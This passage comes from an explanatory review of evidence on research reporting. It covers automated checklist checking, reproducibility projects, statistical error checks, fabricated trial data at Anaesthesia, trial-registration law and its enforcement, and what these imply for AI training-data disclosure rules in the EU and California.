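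Automated checks have run into similar trouble with PRISMA, the reporting guideline for reviews of many studies. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) cites earlier work in which models overestimated compliance by 23% to 30% compared with human experts, and concludes that performance is still too weak for fully automated evaluation. A checker that overestimates compliance would be a poor substitute for the specialist at BMJ Open, who was useful for finding gaps.

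Human assessors are also an imperfect standard. In the PLOS ONE trial, two trained assessors agreed almost completely on some questions but no more often than chance would predict on others. The automated studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their error rates may overstate the problem today. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) are developing better material for training and testing such checkers, based on 200 articles that people have annotated in detail.

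These studies test whether a model scores papers correctly. Finding out whether authors would improve their papers in response would take a randomised trial like the one at BMJ Open. Authors can also use the technology themselves. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool that selects the right checklist for a manuscript and fills it in. Six of the 12 teams in Blanco's 2018 sample submitted the wrong version of CONSORT, a basic error that such a tool could prevent. But if authors submit the software's answers without reading them, an editor will learn even less from a completed checklist about how carefully they reviewed their own paper.

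## Does fuller reporting help others reproduce results or find errors?

Journals want papers to report more detail so that other people can repeat the work or catch mistakes, but researchers have seldom checked whether the extra detail helps with either.

People can repeat a study in two ways. In a reproduction, they run the same analysis on the same data, so a different answer points to a mistake in the data, the code or the write-up. In a replication, they collect new data, so it can also fail because the original result was a fluke or because the second team unknowingly ran a slightly different experiment.

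### Few studies test the link directly

Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, looked for every study that had tested a way of making research easier to reproduce or replicate, such as a journal policy, a training course or a reporting guideline. Their August 2023 search led to 105 studies. Only 15 of these checked whether anyone could reproduce or replicate results. The other 90 measured a stand-in, usually whether authors shared their materials or described their methods. Fifteen of the 105 tested reporting guidelines or standards, but these may include few or none of the 15 that checked reproducibility or replicability. Only five of the 105 were randomised experiments. Sixty had generally positive conclusions, and at least 45 of those measured a stand-in.

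It is easy to mistake scores for a paper's design and reporting for a measure of whether its results can be reproduced. For *Weaknesses in Experimental Design and Reporting Decrease the Likelihood of Reproducibility* (2022), Williams, Chu and colleagues scored about 200 papers from three heart-research journals on 40 questions, most of them based on ARRIVE. They also calculated how likely the statistical tests in such papers were to detect a real effect. They concluded that much of the research had a low probability of being reproducible, but they did not try to reproduce any of it. Their inference is reasonable, since a small experiment without blinding is more likely to mislead, but it assumes that weak design and reporting predict failure to reproduce, which is what needs testing.

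In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct test by repeating 150 published studies of medical treatments with the same healthcare databases as the original teams. The original and repeated estimates had a correlation of 0.85, and the researchers attributed the larger discrepancies to incomplete reporting and database updates. This is evidence that missing details make results harder to reproduce, but it does not show that a guideline would have supplied those details.

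Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this question, in which journals enforce a checklist for some papers but not others and outsiders then try to reproduce the results of both. The available evidence is indirect and comes from people who tried to repeat or check published work and recorded what they needed.

### Repeating an experiment from the paper

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to replicate 193 experiments from 53 high-impact laboratory papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write a protocol for any of the experiments from the paper and its supplements alone, and always had to ask the original authors for more information. About half (99 of 193) needed moderate, strong or extreme clarification.

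In one of the easier cases, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the materials and the density of the cells at one stage. In one of the hardest, the paper left out how many cells were injected into each mouse and exactly when the measurements were taken.

The team also needed the original numerical results to work out how large an effect to expect and how many animals or samples to use. Only four experiments had made any of this data public. For 131 (68%), the team obtained no data even after contacting the authors. They sometimes had to estimate averages from the heights of bars in published graphs.

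Authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For another 32%, they gave no help or did not reply. Larger requests received only slightly less help (a correlation of −0.20), so the amount of work involved explains little of the difference. Outsiders' ability to test a finding therefore depended heavily on the authors' goodwill, which would have mattered less if the papers had been complete.

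However, poor reporting was only one of the reasons that the project completed 50 experiments instead of the planned 193. Protocols for 87 experiments passed peer review, and these were far more detailed than the original papers. Laboratories started 76 of these experiments and had to change the procedure in 51. One experiment required at least 80% of the tumour cells to carry a working copy of an added gene. The laboratory never reached that level, despite obtaining new cells and following the original authors' suggestions. Delays and rising costs ended other attempts. The 50 completed experiments came from 23 papers, and the whole process took an average of 197 weeks.

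*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of 50 replication experiments. The team could test statistical significance for 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers. The replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 42 of these (43%). If the original results had been accurate, about 87% should have replicated this way. The median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

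Replications were no more likely to succeed when the original authors had given good clarifications or shared their materials. The sample was small and included only experiments that the team had finished, so the team could have missed a modest relationship. But there is no reason to expect a strong one, because a clear description lets another laboratory carry out a test that may show the finding was wrong, which is as useful for scrutiny as a success. The number of findings outsiders can test at all is a better measure of the value of full reporting, and missing details clearly reduced that number.

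Incomplete papers also prevented the team from investigating why some findings failed to replicate. The team could not test whether experiments with blinding and randomisation replicated more often, because none of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding and only one reported randomisation.

### Re-running an analysis

Reanalysing existing data is much quicker than repeating a laboratory experiment, and it compares a written description more directly with the material it describes. The largest recent attempt was part of SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. The original researchers made their data available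 for only 144 of the papers (24%). For 38 others, the team obtained the public or third-party sources used to build the original datasets.

In completed checks of 143 papers, analysts reproduced the results of 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Results counted as approximately reproduced if effects were within 15% of the published figures and p-values within 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Success depended heavily on the materials the analysts had. The table's figures come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), except for the middle row, which comes from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues. The counts in that manuscript differ slightly from the published ones.

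| What the analysts had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data, but no code | 73% | 43% |
| Only the original sources, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 38% | 11% |

In the second row, the analysts had to write new code from the paper's description of the analysis. In the third, they also had to rely on its description of how the authors selected and prepared the data. The more the analysts depended on written descriptions, the less often they reproduced the published result. They may fail even if the result is correct, because the authors did not mention a choice they made, such as dropping certain respondents, or because the analysts misunderstood it.

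The table does not prove that sharing caused the better results. Researchers who expect to share their files may be more careful, and those who already have tidy files may be more willing to share them. Papers in economics and political science shared more and reproduced better, which may reflect stricter journals or other habits in those fields. The middle row also covers only about 22 papers. According to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, the proportion of sampled journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. Repeating the study on newer papers could therefore help show whether such rules work.

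Data and code files can also expose mistakes that no description would reveal, because authors cannot report a bug they do not know about, even on a thorough checklist. Even with the authors' own data and code, analysts could not get close to the published result for about 9% of papers. Abel Brodeur, an economist who runs a similar project, told The New York Times (2026) that "sometimes the coding errors are crazy".

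A reproducible result may still be wrong. Other SCORE teams tested 164 papers using new data and replicated only 49% of them. At least five analysts also independently reanalysed each of 100 papers using methods they considered reasonable, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that these measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

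An outsider trying to rebuild a training set from an EU training-data summary would have less information than the analysts in the bottom row of the table. A social science paper at least describes which records its authors kept and how they analysed them, whereas the EU template does not require developers to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their data or the details of their quality filtering.

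### Errors that show in the printed numbers

Readers can find some errors in a paper by doing simple arithmetic on the numbers it reports. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools for finding such errors, including the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated number of participants.

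Suppose that 20 patients each rate their pain as a whole number from 0 to 10, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no total gives 3.47. Either at least one of the printed figures is wrong or the paper has left something out. Perhaps one patient did not answer and the other 19 ratings add up to 66, which would give a mean of 3.47.

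With 20 participants, only one in five means printed to two decimal places is possible, so the test would catch about 80% of means made up at random. It catches fewer as the sample grows, because the possible means are 1/n apart, where n is the number of participants. Once n reaches 100, every two-decimal mean is possible. The test also needs data in whole units, so it can check a count or a single rating, but not body weight measured to several decimal places.

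The software Statcheck does a similar check on statistical tests. Many papers report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so Statcheck extracts all three from the text, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch. Suppose a paper compares two groups and reports t = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. The standard two-sided calculation gives p = 0.07, which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The mismatch could be an error, or the authors may have used a one-sided test without making that clear. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, and here it would give 0.03.

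Both tools depend on reported numbers that constrain one another. Neither can check a mean without a sample size, or a p-value without a test statistic. Fuller reporting helps here because each added sample size or test statistic gives readers another calculation to verify. In the cancer biology project, statcheck would have had little to work on, because the original papers reported statistical analyses for only 78 of the 193 experiments, and for 16 of those the team could not tell which test was used.

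The benefit depends on which details authors add. A sentence about the animals' cages makes a paper more complete under ARRIVE but does not help readers check its numbers. Most of the information in the EU template is also hard to cross-check. The template requires only broad size bands and no amounts for individual datasets, so readers cannot add up the sources and compare the sum with a total.

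Mo and colleagues point out another serious limitation of these checks. Someone who invents plausible patients and calculates the averages and p-values correctly will pass both tests, because the printed numbers all come from the same invented dataset and will agree with one another.

### Errors that show only in the records

The best-known evidence on how much more a checker can find in the underlying records comes from *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, assessed all 526 randomised trials it received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he requested and examined the individual patient data.

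These records were spreadsheets with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, while a typical paper gave only ten averages for the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial. Carlisle coloured cells by value to make duplicates stand out, plotted columns to find repeating sequences, and examined the final digits of numbers. He also recalculated the results in the manuscript and compared the trial with its protocol and the authors' other papers.

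He counted data as false if he found duplicated rows or columns, impossible values, incorrect calculations, or material copied from published work. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the problems were bad enough that a journal would have retracted the paper.

| Trials | Number | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
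| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All submissions | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

One trial went through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019, and the journal asked for the data only that month. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that whole segments were copies of one another. He spent more than 24 hours on the file. In another case, he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

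The difference between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of having the records, because until March 2019 Carlisle asked for data only when something had made him suspicious, such as earlier false data from the same authors or groups that looked unusually alike at the start. He asked for data from only 16 of 314 trials in that period, and eight of the 16 contained false data. Trials that he already distrusted were therefore much more likely to end up in the group with spreadsheets.

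The journal then began requesting data at submission from authors in the countries that sent it the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. After this change, Carlisle obtained data for 137 of 212 trials. The requests now depended less on suspicion about a particular paper, but the choice of countries could still distort the comparison if false data was more common there than elsewhere.

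A fairer comparison includes all the trials submitted before and after the change, whether or not Carlisle saw their data. He found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before and 61 of 212 (29%) after. The share he classed as zombies rose from 3% to 17%. By this measure, detection of false data increased about 7.5-fold, compared with 27-fold in the simple comparison of trials with and without spreadsheets. The policy still produced a very large increase, even though it reached only 65% of the later trials.

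It is far more likely that Carlisle found more because he had more to examine than that authors became much less honest in the spring of 2019. A change in where the trials came from does not explain the increase either. Mainland China's share of submissions rose from 15% to 23%, but the detection rate among Chinese trials also rose, from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49, and the rate increased in each of the five countries that submitted the most trials.

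Some of the increase could reflect a change in how Carlisle judged trials. He made all the judgements alone, knowing who had written each paper and where, and he became less willing to trust authors who had submitted a zombie trial before. He acknowledges that his classifications are opinions and asks whether his expectations about China and Egypt influenced what he found. A second assessor who did not know the authors or countries would have made the results more convincing. Carlisle also sometimes missed false data until his second or third look at a spreadsheet.

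The 44% figure is also not an estimate of fraud, because incorrect calculations counted as false data. The journal published two of the trials after working with the authors to correct what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors, though duplicated blocks of patient data are much harder to explain as accidents.

The printed summaries gave little sign of false data. For each trial, Carlisle had calculated a p-value for how likely chance was to produce the reported differences between groups in characteristics such as age and height before treatment. Very small p-values should be rare if researchers assign patients properly at random. But 61 of the 73 trials with false data had p-values above 0.01, the threshold that one leading medical journal has used to trigger an investigation, so a journal that requested records only for trials below it would have missed those 61.

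Carlisle identified three zombie trials from what they reported, without a spreadsheet. One reported 32 percentages or counts, and the number of patients was even in every case. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in four billion. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong. The third copied data and graphs from a published paper.

Summary checks can also raise false alarms. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied Carlisle's method to 568 published trials from across medicine. In 26.2% of them, the groups were suspiciously alike or different, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some authors had probably confused two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the standard error, and allowing for this reduced the figure to 20.6%. The method also assumes that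 a patient's characteristics are unrelated, but some are related, such as height and weight. When they assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the characteristics in a trial, only 9.2% of the trials looked extreme. Few trials are likely to have such strong correlations throughout, so some of the excess is probably real. An extreme result is a reason to ask for the records, but it cannot show by itself that anyone invented data.

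Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials submitted to Anaesthesia between March 2019 and March 2020. They labelled 62 as "concerning" because of failures of research integrity, and 51 of these contained false data. The worst trials each took place at a single hospital or other site and tended to have fewer authors, but the researchers could not otherwise reliably tell them from the rest. They concluded that finding such trials often depends on individual patient data. The study supports Carlisle's conclusion but does not independently confirm it, because it covers essentially the same submissions as his later period and uses the journal's original investigations.

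Detecting false data in a trial did not always prevent its publication. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data had since appeared in journals, including 15 he had classed as zombies. Authors could submit rejected papers elsewhere, and confidentiality rules discouraged editors from warning one another. The journal also found it very hard to persuade universities and other employers to investigate.

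### Who can obtain the records

Access to records depends on who asks for them and when. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a request for individual patient data from 62 trials that had supported the approval of medicines in Europe. The researchers received data for 10. Ioannidis (2024), in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, recalls a similar request to trial authors published in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, two journals whose policies say trial data should be available to anyone who asks. Almost half sent their datasets.

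When Ioannidis and his colleagues reanalysed those datasets, they obtained results very similar to the published ones. This is compatible with Carlisle's findings. The trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine had already passed peer review at selective journals, and researchers with something to hide could have ignored the request for data. Reanalysis also checks only whether the data produce the published results, so it would not expose a fabricated dataset that had been analysed correctly. Carlisle found false data by looking for patterns that real patients would be unlikely to produce.

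Authors are more cooperative while they are waiting for a journal's decision. Between June 2023 and February 2024, *Anaesthesia* asked for data and code for every trial it sent to peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) analysed 68 of these submissions. In 59 cases (87%), authors supplied individual patient data, even though 53 of the manuscripts had said nothing about whether it was available. Authors clearly supplied their statistical code in only 24 cases. Some may not have known what the journal wanted, since several sent files labelled as code that contained none.

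Bramley did not check whether the data led to the published results, so his study cannot show how many errors the journal could have caught. But in six of the 68 trials, the request alone prompted authors to find mistakes in their manuscripts and ask to correct them. The study had no comparison group, so some of these authors might have noticed the mistakes anyway. Bramley thinks they checked their work because they expected someone else to check it.

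## Does disclosure work better when the law requires it?

If a journal refuses a paper, its authors can send it to another, as some did after *Anaesthesia* found false data in their trials. A law applies to everyone within its scope, and a regulator can fine those who ignore it. For example, since 2007 US law has required the organisers of many clinical trials to describe them in a public register and post the results there.

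### Registering trials and posting results

ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000, is the world's largest register of clinical trials. Each entry lists who can take part and which outcomes the researchers will measure. The primary outcome is the main test of the treatment, such as the share of patients who die within a year. Secondary outcomes are further measures, such as blood pressure.

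The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 makes the sponsor, meaning the company, university or other body that starts the trial, responsible for disclosure. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the last measurement of the primary outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law covers only some trials of drugs and medical devices. It leaves out phase 1 trials (the earliest tests of a drug in people) and studies that only observe patients, as described in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

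The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, enforces the law in stages. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties, the agency first sends a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and can impose fines if the sponsor still hasn't acted after 30 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum fine in 2026 at $15,107 a day and notes that the government can also withhold grants.

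### How many sponsors comply

For almost a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered, so nobody could measure compliance reliably. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 settled the question, and the first results under it were due a year later.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) draws on the whole register, which contained 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and late for another 964. They had not submitted any for the other 1,523 (36.2%). The share submitted on time had not improved since July 2018.

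Experienced sponsors were much more likely to report on time. After adjustment for other differences, the odds were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Companies also did better than universities and hospitals. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4% of its own trials reported on time.

Even so, a weakly enforced law probably gets more results published than no law. Almost all the trials in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* fell outside the American mandate. In October 2020, about 90% of those due to report results under the World Health Organization's voluntary standard had none on the register. The comparison is rough because companies sponsored almost half of the American trials and some British results may have appeared elsewhere.

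*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) gives stronger support by comparing similar trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the law. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that preceded the law and for all 41 that it covered. Of the 29 earlier trials that failed to show a clear benefit, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials failed to show a clear benefit, and all six appeared in journals, one with a misleading interpretation.

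Six trials are too few to show how much the law reduced misleading publication. The companies behind them also needed the FDA to approve their drugs, which gave them an unusually strong reason to obey its rules. The sponsors of most trials in DeVito's sample probably had less at stake.

### Warnings without fines

The FDA can impose very large fines but has hardly used its enforcement powers. DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no public record of any enforcement action under the 2017 regulation.

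The FDA has since become somewhat more active. Wicks and Clissold (2026) report in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that, as of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, its public list still showed eight notices and no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

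According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start fining offenders. The FDA agreed to publish but refused to commit to fines, saying it had discretion over when to impose them. European regulators may also be getting stricter. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has begun enforcement measures over missing results.

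On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not completed the register's quality checks. The FDA (2026) said in a press release that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The figure was 36.2% in 2019, but the FDA and DeVito's team identified the trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

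People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, partly to protect their share prices. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise on FDA rules, say most failures they have seen come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito's data fit the lawyers' explanation better. Government bodies, which have no share price to protect, had the worst record, and experienced sponsors had the best. Some companies may still hide bad results, and sponsors that expect no penalty have less reason to become better organised.

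DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines. The apparent rise in compliance since 2019 suggests that it can improve a little without routine fines. But after almost two decades of a legal duty to report, about three in ten trials still lack results.

### What outsiders found by comparing documents

A register lets readers compare what researchers planned to measure with what they later published. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guideline under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

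For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. They found one for 29 trials and used the register for the other 38, including archived versions of entries that sponsors had since altered. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the paper for each, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. If authors had changed an outcome and said so, the team counted it as correctly reported.

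The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes planned for the 67 trials, but only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes, about five per trial, without telling readers that these were unplanned. The team found at least one breach of the CONSORT reporting guidelines in 58 of the trials and wrote to the journal about each of those trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
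|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

(Mo and colleagues describe the 25% to 96% range as the variation between trials, but it is the variation between journals.)

The journals published 40% of the letters. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print them, while the *BMJ* published them only as online comments, although it formally corrected one trial. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. The journal also denied that it had ever required authors to follow CONSORT.

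The editors' more serious objection was that many of the discrepancies did not matter. The *Annals* editors wrote that planning outcomes in advance is important but "is not an altar at which to worship", and that the discrepancies they reviewed did not change what the trials meant. A missing secondary outcome may be trivial, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any change had misled readers, so their figures cannot settle this.

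Unreported changes are still a problem because readers cannot tell whether a change was harmless or suited the researchers. At the usual threshold, a treatment that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. The COMPare trials had about 14 planned outcomes each, and the chance of an apparent benefit on at least one of 14 unrelated outcomes is about 30% (1 − 0.975¹⁴). Researchers who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often find a success. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which switched outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half of trials.

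In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the register's results tables with papers in high-impact journals on the same late-stage trials, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of trials. Someone with only the paper could not have noticed these discrepancies. An investigator can use them to decide what to ask about, although they don't show which document is right.

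### Did registration reduce the number of positive results?

If researchers used to choose which outcomes to report after seeing their results, fewer trials should report benefits once researchers register outcomes in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency.

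Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on the register before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main finding.

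Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in positive results. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often after 2000 (64%) as before (60%), which counts against the idea that newer drugs faced tougher competition. Journals' preference for positive results could not explain the fall, and large trials of this kind are nearly always published. Better routine care for heart patients, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, is harder to rule out. The agency also became much more involved in designing trials. Because these changes happened around the same time, Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

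Their tables give further reason for caution, because many of the early successes involved intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. But this doesn't explain the whole decline. Among trials whose primary outcome was an event such as death, a stroke or a heart attack, about seven of 14 reported a benefit before 2000, compared with one of 21 afterwards.

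A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened, so their sponsors must have registered them partway through. Registration could have stopped those researchers from changing the primary outcome after seeing the results, but it could not have fixed the outcome at the start. Three of the early successes also had deaths from any cause as their primary outcome, an obvious choice for a large heart trial that researchers would not need to search for.

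Large trials often fail to find a benefit for reasons other than registration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin observed, but their data cannot show how much.

### Why a register makes checking easier

A trial's entry on a register is dated, names specific outcomes and, if the sponsor registers promptly, is written before anyone knows the results. Authors can't secretly change it to fit their findings, because the register keeps the old versions. But they complete the CONSORT checklist submitted with a manuscript after seeing the results, and readers have no earlier record to compare it with.

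Registration also produces a list of trials that should have results. Without it, DeVito and colleagues could have counted posted results but not missing ones. They later built a public website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor.

Vague entries greatly reduce these benefits. If a sponsor registers "improvement in heart health" as the primary outcome, almost any later measurement will match it. Even precise entries take work to check. Mo and colleagues describe comparisons between registers and papers as still largely manual in 2026, and see automating them as a major missed opportunity.

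### Can disclosure change conduct if few people read it?

Supporters of mandates also argue that organisations behave better when they have to publish, even if hardly anyone reads the result. Their best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each factory's figures. The inventory sets no limits on pollution, yet reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by nearly half in about a decade.

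Investors seem to have noticed the figures. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. This did not require many people to read the inventory, because a newspaper could rank the worst polluters and managers could see where their own company stood.

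Critics doubt that pollution fell as much as factories reported. Factories estimate their own releases, and they may change how they estimate without changing how much they release. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements. *What Do We Really Know?* (Lori Bennear, 2008) examined Massachusetts factories that stopped reporting a chemical because they used less of it than the legal threshold. Their remaining pollution was no longer counted in the totals, and Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the state's reported decline. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so disclosure cannot account for all of the real reduction.

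From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on water quality, and the larger ones had to mail it to every household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. Most customers cannot switch suppliers, so the improvement probably came about because managers wanted to avoid complaints and embarrassment.

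The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure rarely works. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book examine rules that require businesses and professionals to inform ordinary people, such as loan disclosures, privacy policies and medical consent forms. These rules work only if lawmakers choose the right facts, businesses present them clearly, and people read them, understand them and make better decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people don't want to study unfamiliar and complicated subjects, and that each new form leaves less attention for the others. They think lawmakers keep adding forms because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people. They also think disclosure can replace rules that would protect the public better.

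Their argument is strong against the consumer case for California's AB 2013, whose author expected people to use the summaries to decide which AI systems to trust. Someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to study a list of datasets first. The argument is weaker against disclosure meant for specialists. Richard Craswell replied in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that some disclosure rules aim to change what sellers offer, so testing whether consumers understand a form can miss the benefit. The pollution and water evidence supports him, but in both cases organisations had to publish figures that outsiders could compare and that measured the harm itself. A list of training sources describes what went into a model and doesn't measure harm.

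### How AI developers' incentives differ from those of trial sponsors

The possible fines are larger for AI developers, at least in Europe. A sponsor that ignores the trials law for a year could be fined about $5.5 million per trial at the current maximum rate. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that breaks the AI Act's disclosure rule could be fined up to €300 million. But the FDA's record shows that a large maximum fine has little effect if the regulator never imposes one. Whether developers take the EU's fines seriously will depend on how the AI Office uses them.

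The AI Office also has fewer organisations to watch, since a small number of companies make the most widely used AI models, while thousands of sponsors run trials. If large AI developers behave like large trial sponsors, they should be the most likely to publish on time, and universities and small companies that release open models may need more reminders. Journalists and investors already follow the large developers and would notice if a famous model had no summary, but they would find it harder to compare two summaries. All providers that trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text tick the same box in the EU template, so nobody can rank them by quantity as newspapers ranked polluters.

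Disclosure carries different commercial risks for drug companies and AI developers. A patent usually still protects a drug after its maker posts the trial results, so the main risk is that the results are bad. AI developers often depend on rivals not knowing which data they used, as xAI argued in its lawsuit against California. They therefore have a reason to be vague even when nothing is wrong with the data, and a vague summary is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a flaw.

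Drug companies also need the FDA's permission to sell a new medicine, which may be why Zou and colleagues found perfect compliance among trials that supported approved drugs. Neither the EU's disclosure rule nor California's requires developers to have a summary approved before they release a model.

The AI rules differ most from trial registration in what outsiders can use to check a disclosure. Neither AI rule requires developers to register their data before training. Developers write the summary once they know how the model performs and which sources have become controversial, and outsiders have no earlier public entry to check it against. Outsiders can see from a trial register that a sponsor never posted its results, but they may not be able to tell from a summary that a developer left out a dataset.

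COMPare worked because each trial left at least two public documents written at different times. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a second document is the confidential technical documentation required by the AI Act. The AI Office could compare it with the public summary, but an outside auditor could not.

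## What have AI developers disclosed under the new laws?

For months after the EU's disclosure rule took effect in August 2025, only a few small organisations published training-data summaries. The leading developers published theirs between March and August 2026, as the date approached when the AI Office could start fining them, and most of what they disclosed is vague.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has compiled the most complete record of these summaries. It searches for them and grades them.

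### How the lab grades a summary

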